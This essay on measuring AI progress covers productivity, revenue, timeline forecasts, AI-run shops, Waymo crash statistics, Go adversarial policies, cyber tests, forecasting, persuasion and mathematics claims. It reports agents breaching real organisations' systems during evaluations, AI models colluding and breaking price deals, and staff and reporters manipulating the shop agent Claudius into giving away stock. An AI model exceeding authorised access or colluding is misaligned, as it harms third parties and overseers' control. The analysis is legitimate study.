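The standard precedent is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Productivity growth in manufacturing surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

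The precedent shows that a good technology can have weak early results, but firms that reorganised around a useless one would suffer the same dip and never recover from it. The 40 years also aren't a good forecast for AI, because factory owners had to rebuild or replace their buildings, while a firm can install new software in a day.

### Productivity and output in 2026

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. AI can't explain all of that improvement, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT came out. Growth in the latest year was also slightly below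 the average since 2019.

Growth looked stronger in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6%. But in the same release, the Bureau revised second-quarter growth from 1.4% to 2.1%, a correction as large as the difference between the two periods.

A real effect could easily go undetected in figures this uncertain. Suppose that the 41% of people who use AI at work each save 2% of their hours (an invented figure). Output per hour would rise by about 0.8%, or less than 0.3 percentage points a year if spread over three years.

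Output figures also include the construction of AI infrastructure. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. A Japanese-language report from HeadTopics (2026) attributes the revision mainly to AI-related consumption and business investment, and says business investment grew at a rate of 21.8%. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not its computers do useful work, although imported chips don't count towards the total.

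The scale of investment shows what companies expect from AI. According to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026), the five largest cloud companies were on track to invest more than $650 billion in 2026, which the article considers justifiable only if their customers eventually become more productive.

### Profits

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey published in August, found that eight in ten respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity. But the share who said it had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax was essentially the same as a year earlier, at 37% according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year* (2026). McKinsey also found that, over the same year, the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40%.

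AI's effect on profits may have grown even though the figure stayed at 37%. An organisation whose profits rose 1% because of AI last year and 5% this year would count once in each survey. Large effects were rare in McKinsey's previous survey, however, where only about 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI.

Profit can also fail to reflect gains that go to others. If every accounting firm uses AI to finish tax returns in half the time, competition may lower the price of a return, which benefits customers but may leave the firms' profits unchanged. A firm that adopts AI early could earn high profits until its competitors catch up. Profit is therefore a reasonable measure of whether AI gives a firm an advantage, but a poor measure of how much work AI does.

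### Jobs

The best-known evidence on employment comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In August 2025, they used payroll records to show that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed workers. Their August 2026 update puts this group's employment 19% below that of its peers. The update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and the national figures are consistent with that. IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month.

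Critics point out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and that technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring around the time ChatGPT came out. The Stanford researchers answered part of this criticism by comparing workers within the same firm, which controls for anything that affected the whole firm equally, but not for a shock that fell mainly on junior programmers. A separate Yale Budget Lab analysis from October 2025 found no discernible disruption across the labour market as a whole, but a broad average could hide a problem for a small group of young workers.

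Even if AI were proven to affect jobs, it would be hard to infer from that how fast AI is progressing. Better AI could lead a firm to hire fewer juniors because it needs less help, or more of them because each one can now do more. Firms may also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported a reduction, but 39% expected one in the following year.

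### What the revenue of AI companies shows

The revenue of AI companies has grown much faster than any of these figures. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

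OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its growth in early 2026 was equivalent to about 80-fold a year. A company that triples in one quarter would grow by about that much in a year if the next three quarters matched it.

The higher figures come from press reports with unnamed sources. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The Axios figure would mean that OpenAI's revenue grew about 70% in under two months, so it may be based on a different definition.

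Revenue has an advantage over benchmark scores because it shows that customers paid for the product. A customer who keeps paying probably finds it useful. But customers also pay for trials, for features they hope will improve, and for subscriptions that staff never use. If a company halves its price and customers use 50% more, revenue falls by a quarter while use of AI grows. Free users add nothing to revenue, however much they benefit. Revenue can also overstate growth in output. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose far faster than the number of code changes developers completed.

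AI companies are also still small compared with the economy. OpenAI's $40 billion in revenue and Anthropic's reported $65 billion together equal about a thousandth of the roughly $100 trillion world economy. Even if customers received three dollars of benefit for every dollar they spent, the total benefit would be only about 0.3% of the economy. Revenue could therefore triple in a year without visibly changing economic growth.

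### Combining time horizon, uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project tries to use benchmark and outcome evidence together. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which they define as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their earlier forecasts relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, so in August 2026 they added coding uplift and revenue to their forecasts.

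The uplift method starts from how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no improvement, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady pace. If *U* is uplift and *T* is the doubling time, the wait is

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{U_{\text{target}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. At that rate, uplift would reach the target in about 21 months, in May 2028. It would take 33 months if the current uplift were 1.2, which is close to the better of METR's two estimates from its second trial.

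The doubling time is also uncertain because it comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would be a doubling about every two months. But the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code, and the later one was a geometric mean for a newer model. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time partly because the newer model was above Anthropic's usual trend. Their rate, like the one from METR's survey, is reliable only if respondents exaggerated about equally each time.

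For revenue, the AI Futures Project uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 index points:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} \times 10^{\Delta E / 15}$$

Here Δ*E* is the gain in points, and each point goes with about 17% more revenue. The top score rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 161 a year later, so the formula gives a 5.4-fold increase. The leading company's run rate rose about fivefold, from OpenAI's $13 billion to Anthropic's reported $65 billion. The formula fits well, but the forecasters derived the relationship from largely the same history. They also acknowledge that revenue depends on profit margins and how much computing power companies reserve for customers. They expect growth to slow to between five and seven times a year.

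All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the methods share a model of how computing power and software will improve, and the forecasters chose many of the inputs themselves. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

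### Grading a scenario against events

The same group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025, and has since compared it with what happened. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up.

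Coding uplift had fallen furthest behind the scenario, partly because the scenario's starting estimate was too high. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said it had published the scenario before METR's first trial found that AI slowed programmers down. It later concluded that uplift in early 2025 had been lower than it had assumed, and that by late 2025 uplift had only reached about the level assumed for the start. Measured from the original estimate, uplift had hardly changed all year, even though the group believed it had risen significantly.

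Some predictions about society were wrong. The scenario predicted that China would consolidate its AI companies by mid-2026, which hadn't happened, and the forecasters called their prediction about AI's prominence in public opinion their biggest error. An average across benchmarks, uplift, revenue and politics can help track one scenario, but it doesn't measure how fast AI itself is improving.

In November the group changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attributed this mostly to METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR had guessed that AI caused around 80% of the rise in Anthropic's rate of progress to 1.9 times its earlier level. On that guess, AI alone raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), five months ahead of the scenario. This had less than a 4% chance in the most aggressive version of the group's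 August model. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times, which would put AI's part between 1.2 and 2.6 times if its share were still 80%.

All the forecasters now expected an AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company to arrive in 2027. Most of the forecasters' methods gave that year, but extrapolating the uplift that staff reported still gave mid-2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of such a system arriving in 2027 below 50%.

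### Missing ability or slow spread

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute weak economic results to slow adoption, while Patel attributes them to abilities that AI lacks. Both explanations predict small effects now, but their more specific predictions differ.

| Observation | If ability is missing | If spread is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Results at AI companies and start-ups, which have few obstacles to using AI | Modest | Far ahead of other firms |
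| A better model in an unchanged workplace | Results improve soon after release | Little improvement |
| The same model at firms that adopted AI years apart | Similar results | Long-standing users do much better |
| Reasons for abandoning AI projects | Errors and time spent checking | Training, legal approval or old software |

Evidence from AI companies is mixed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark forecasts imply. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than those forecasts predicted. Slow adoption probably doesn't explain the gap, because OpenAI's staff have early access to its models and strong reasons to use them. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't published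 comparably detailed figures.

Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Progress at the company had only roughly doubled in speed. Staff may have exaggerated, but individuals would also gain more than the company if it was slow to adapt the rest of its work to AI.

The other observations are also inconclusive. Demirer and colleagues saw a jump after a better model came out, which suggests that the earlier models' limited ability had been holding developers back. He and colleagues found a steadier rise, which could reflect slow learning.

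Firms adopted AI about as fast as they expected to, but fewer cut staff because of it than had expected to. In the Census Bureau's survey around the end of 2025, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and about 22% were using it by July. In McKinsey's survey, the number of organisations that cut staff because of AI was less than half the number that had expected to. The two surveys cover different firms, but together they suggest that slow purchasing was not the main limit on AI's effect on staffing. Either the systems couldn't do enough of the work, or firms hadn't yet reorganised enough to let them.

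## How AI performs against opponents and in uncontrolled settings

An AI system that runs a business by itself doesn't need a firm to reorganise around it, so slow adoption explains less of its results. But it has to deal with other people, some of whom gain from its mistakes, such as a customer who wants a lower price or an opponent in a game.

A benchmark's questions stay the same whatever the model answers, but people adapt. A customer who is refused a discount can try another story, then tell colleagues which one worked. If a shopkeeping agent refuses 99% of dishonest requests and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 succeeds. Others can then use the same trick, so the agent's real refusal rate falls well below 99%.

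The effects of mistakes also last longer outside a test. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on simulated vending businesses, notes that many evaluations end with a completed task or sale, whereas a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards. An agent that spends its money on hats nobody wants can't buy drinks next week. Conditions also change, as when a supplier stops delivering. And rare events can matter more than average performance, as when a car drives well for a million miles and then kills somebody.

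### Running a shop

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, started with a simulated one. *Vending-Bench* (2025) has a model run a vending machine to test whether it can keep acting sensibly over a long period. Each step is very simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated as the run went on.

In early 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic ran a similar test, Project Vend, with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered messages from customers, who were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

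Claudius also failed when no opponent was involved. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

Other failures happened because customers haggled. They talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes and giving some items away, including a tungsten cube. Heavy metal cubes had become an office craze, and Claudius sold many of them at a loss. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed this was a good point and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

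In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shopkeeping agent Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It was given customer records, a web browser and a stock list showing what each item had cost. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, with less success. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

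It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the instructions and tools at the same time. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, so the models faced weaker opposition.

Staff had moved on to other tricks, which still worked. Claudius and the chief executive were ready to sign a contract to sell onions at a price fixed months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. In a vote on the chief executive's name, staff misled Claudius into announcing that one of them, Mihir, was the new chief executive.

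Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the set-ups from both phases. The reporters manipulated the agent, Claudius, into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Futurism reports that the agent, which started with $1,000, also ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Claudius became much better at trading with honest customers between the two phases, but there is little sign that it became hard to cheat.

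Andon Labs has since made its simulation harsher. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a simulated year and includes failed deliveries, customers who demand refunds, and suppliers who act against the agent's interests. The score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000.

In another version, the models compete with one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals but soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That isn't directly comparable with the $63,000, because rivals take customers and push down prices. These simulations can include a hostile tactic once somebody has thought of it, but the reporters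 could invent new ones.

The real businesses have become larger too. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs rented a shop in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent built on Claude, $100,000 to run it with two human employees. The founders say they want to find out what such agents can't yet handle, not to make a profit. After five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the shop had taken in about $20,000, the AI had cost about $20,000, and just over $60,000 of the budget was left.

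The real loss is probably larger. If the revenue went back into the budget, Luna had spent about $60,000. But five months' rent and the cost of the AI come to $57,500, which leaves only about $2,500 for stock and two people's wages, so somebody is probably paying other bills from outside the budget.

Luna, an AI store manager, charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the policy it had written. A clerk quoted by Slashdot said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

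Other AI-run businesses are struggling. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up businesses and run them with real money. One business, which sells funeral programmes, has made two sales and lost $503.

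These losses don't prove that the agents manage worse than people. Many new shops lose money, and nobody ran a similar shop nearby with a human manager and the same budget. The forgotten policy and the repeated discounts are better evidence of weak management, because a competent person would be unlikely to make those mistakes wherever the shop was.

### Driving

Driverless cars did well in demonstrations long before they carried many passengers. In 2007, six of them completed the Urban Challenge, a race organised by DARPA, an American defence research agency. The course ran through mock city streets with other traffic but no pedestrians. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, predicted that ordinary people could use driverless cars within five years. Google's project, which became Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and the service stayed small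 for years.

Waymo (2026) compared its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas, using data from more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, regardless of who was at fault.

It took so many miles because serious crashes are rare. Waymo's safety data page equates the 94% with 47 fewer crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 50 and Waymo had about three. The human rate is therefore about one serious crash every 4.4 million miles. If crashes happen independently, at an average of one every *M* miles, the chance of having none in *m* miles is

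$$P(\text{no crash}) = e^{-m/M}$$

Waymo (2023) reported only two collisions of the kind drivers normally report to the police in its first million driverless miles. But a car as dangerous as a human driver would have had an 80% chance of driving that far without a serious crash. To bring that chance down to 5%, Waymo needed about 13 million miles without a serious crash, or three times the average distance human drivers travel between such crashes. On American roads there is roughly one death every 80 million miles, so the same standard would require about 240 million miles without a death, more than Waymo's entire record.

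The 94% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 99%, accounting only for chance, so the cars' advantage is large even at the lower end. But three crashes are far too few to show whether the cars became safer from one year to the next, and the miles come from several generations of software. There is also too little data to judge individual cities. In Atlanta, where Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles, human drivers would have had only about one serious crash over that distance at the average rate.

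Waymo did this analysis itself, and outsiders can't easily repeat it for the industry. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an institute funded by American insurers, explains that companies must report crashes but not how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but outsiders can't calculate the crash rate of a rival that doesn't.

Human crash rates are also difficult to use for comparison, because people don't report every minor collision, and drivers face different roads and weather. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier Waymo study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and separated crashes into eleven types. This kind of breakdown can reveal a type of crash that the cars handle badly, even when their overall crash rate looks good.

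Self-driving cars operate in an uncontrolled setting but rarely face opponents. Although other drivers make mistakes and sometimes behave aggressively, almost all of them want to avoid a crash. A safe record in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would cope with someone determined to cause a crash.

### Opponents built to beat one Go program

The board game Go shows what a determined opponent can do. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and later programs became much stronger than any human.

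*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The researchers trained another program solely to beat it. Their program won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, though it wasn't better at Go in general. KataGo failed to detect that the stones were in danger, even when it searched up to ten million steps before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

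KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence by training new attackers, one of which won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developers added positions from that attacker to KataGo's training, another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched more deeply. The defence helped, since the original attack had won more often against the undefended program, but it didn't remove the weakness.

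Ordinary matches had given no sign of this problem. A rating based on them measures how well a program plays against opponents who are trying to play good Go, and KataGo's opponents had little reason to build strange rings. The rating was correct, but it didn't mean that KataGo would beat everyone. A program can also get stronger every year against normal opponents and still be beatable by anyone who studies it for long enough.

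### Attacking a network nobody defends

In computer security, the AI is often the attacker, and the question is how well it would do if somebody tried to stop it. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level security puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. But each puzzle tests only one skill, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and the institute estimates a human expert would need 20 hours.

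Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later, a newer version of the same model completed them in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which no model had done before. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

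The rise from three successes to six is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because chance would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely.

The institute acknowledged that its network was an easier target than most real ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that it had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. In a long attack, even poor defenders could make a big difference. Suppose that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, and that they stop any attack they notice. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on an undefended network would succeed

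$$0.6 \times 0.95^{32} \approx 12\%$$

of the time on the defended one. With a 1% chance of noticing each step, the figure would be 43%. These percentages are invented, and a real attacker might avoid the steps that are easiest to notice. The Decoder reports that the institute is building harder tests with active defences, which should replace such guesses with measurements.

In 2026, agents also gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These incidents show that the ability wasn't confined to undefended practice networks, though they weren't designed as measurements and don't show how often such attacks would succeed. An agent can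 look more capable in an uncontrolled setting than its scores suggest, because it may find a target or a combination of actions that no test designer had included.

### Contests against human experts

Forecasting competitions are an unusually good test of AI in uncontrolled settings because no model can have memorized answers that don't exist yet. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had predicted events such as whether an American state would restrict data centres.

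Professional forecasters still beat the bots in a Metaculus tournament that ran from January to April 2026 and had 297 scored questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, found AI systems about level with the best human forecasters on its own questions.

The winner of a large contest has usually been lucky as well as skilled. Three AIs finishing in the top five is harder to attribute to luck, although systems built on similar language models could all be lucky on the same questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likens such results more to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. A year earlier, the forecaster believed that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close.

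Contestants in a forecasting cup face little opposition, because their rivals can't change what happens in the world. Bettors in a market face more, because every bet needs somebody to take the other side. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth, had made about 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was among the best returns in the history of the Kalshi market and can't be typical.

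The AIs are also weaker on some kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts, which ask how one event would affect the chance of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in Forecasting Research Institute tests about a year earlier, the AIs did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Conditional forecasts are the kind governments most need when choosing between policies.

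*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments tested AI systems against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and world championship debaters. The AI was more persuasive, even when the experts had chosen the issue, researched it beforehand, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000.

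In the last experiment, which measured a delivered outcome, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. This answers the objection that people might change their survey answers without changing what they do.

Much of the AI's advantage came from providing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. The advantage still matters, because a political campaign that used AI would have no reason to slow it down. All the conversations were in writing, which is a better reason for caution, because fundraisers often work face to face, where their voice and manner help them. People might also grow more suspicious of AI persuaders as they meet more of them, which a single set of experiments can't measure.

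### Which abilities survive opposition

The AI systems did best when they could choose their own approach and needed to succeed only some of the time. A persuader can pick the arguments that suit the listener and loses little when a conversation fails. An attacker can succeed by breaking into only one network in ten. For such abilities, a test without opponents may overstate how often AI will succeed, but it can still be a correct warning that AI will sometimes succeed.

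Systems did much worse when they had to withstand anyone's attempts to beat or exploit them. Claudius could bargain sensibly with most customers and still lose its stock to the few who kept trying, and KataGo lost to a strategy that no normal player would use. Safe driving requires a car to avoid even rare errors, but few people try to cause them. Waymo's cars meet that requirement in the areas where they operate. There is no comparable evidence that AI shopkeepers can resist people who want to cheat them.

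Testing models against a fixed set of old tricks would be a poor way to measure progress in resisting opponents, since developers can train against those tricks, as KataGo's did. It would be fairer to give new attackers the same time and money against each new model and record how often they win. Anthropic came close to this when it let reporters attack both the old and new versions of its shop. If attackers need ten times as much effort each year to achieve the same success, the systems are becoming more robust, even though somebody still beats them every time.

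## How claimed achievements have been checked

Claims about mathematics should be easier to settle than claims about running a shop, because a mathematical problem doesn't change in response to whoever is trying to solve it, and a correct proof stays correct. Even so, one well-known AI claim in mathematics was discredited almost at once, and mathematicians are still checking others months after companies announced them.

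### Ten problems that were only listed as open

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Mathematician Thomas Bloom began cataloguing them on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom hoped modern methods would resolve the obscure ones and leave a core of difficult problems that showed the limits of mathematical knowledge.

Scientific American reports that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney, who had been using ChatGPT to search the literature, typed in one of these problems and got a reference to an existing solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then found forgotten solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others.

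When Sellke described the results publicly in October 2025, he accurately wrote that the ten problems had been "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers in which others had already solved them. Weil's post is no longer online.

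Bloom could correct this claim as soon as he saw the post, without finding a mistake in the mathematics, because "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Finding lost papers is useful, and a month later *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gave literature search its own chapter, separate from new results. Measuring AI's progress in mathematics by the number of solved problems would count both. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025. Most of that help was literature search, although in many cases models also combined known theorems into new or improved solutions.

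### A fixed list and $300 a problem

AI systems did later solve some Erdős problems that no one had solved before. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) argues that these successes do not amount to a systematic study. Outsiders rarely knew which problems people had tried, with which models, or at what cost.

The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark fixes its problems and test conditions in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 unsolved problems on his site, requiring that a solution to each be good enough for a paper in a high-level journal. All were open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a $300 budget, 72 hours and no internet access. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

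Epoch made further attempts with Astra, mostly to test the effect of larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The rise from two solved problems to five seems to come mainly from the larger budget. Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the official run would have cut it off. Astra solved the first two problems every time, always for less than $300, so a second official run would probably give 3% again. The other models' zeros are less certain because each model had only one attempt. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of the first two problems would still fail both a quarter of the time.

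The score also depends on whether the model can write its proof as computer code that a program can check. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the code version took 1.2 million lines. A model could find a good approach but run out of money before finishing the code.

Other people were also working on the list, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October somebody had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. The share solved is therefore 3% for one model on a small budget, 7% for that model over all of Epoch's attempts, and 25% for everybody two months later. These figures are as different, and as easy to confuse, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

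Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before August. Seventeen in about two months would be a sharp acceleration, and part of it is probably real, since OpenAI was using a more capable model than Astra. But the 17 can include solutions by people, and companies were also putting far more effort into open problems. Running the official test on each new model would separate the effect of better models from that of greater effort. Once solutions to some problems have entered a model's training data, Epoch can leave those problems out and compare all models on the rest.

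### What a proof in Lean establishes

Epoch can mark the answers without a panel of mathematicians because models have to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Given a formal statement of the theorem, Lean checks that every step of the proof follows from definitions, accepted axioms and earlier results. A proof counts only if it adds no axioms of its own and has no gaps, which Lean lets an author mark with the word `sorry`. Epoch also uses a separate checker, Comparator, to check that a model proved the exact statement it was given. If a proof passes, the formal statement is true unless there is a bug in the checking software.

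People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Epoch used AI to translate the 17 Erdős problems that nobody had previously put into Lean, and Bloom compared each translation with the original.

Nor does a Lean proof show that an accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level theorem:

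$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

ChatGPT was given an incorrect proof that factorised the polynomial *p* as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, whereas *p*(0) = 1. When asked for the same argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The theorem was true, but the written proof was still wrong. Someone who saw only that the Lean code had passed might think the written proof had been verified too.

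### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the official versions of the question. OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof, and said it would not claim the prize.

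OpenAI disclosed that a group of about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the proof 88 hours after it launched the first agents, and that they produced about 130 billion tokens. It said GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

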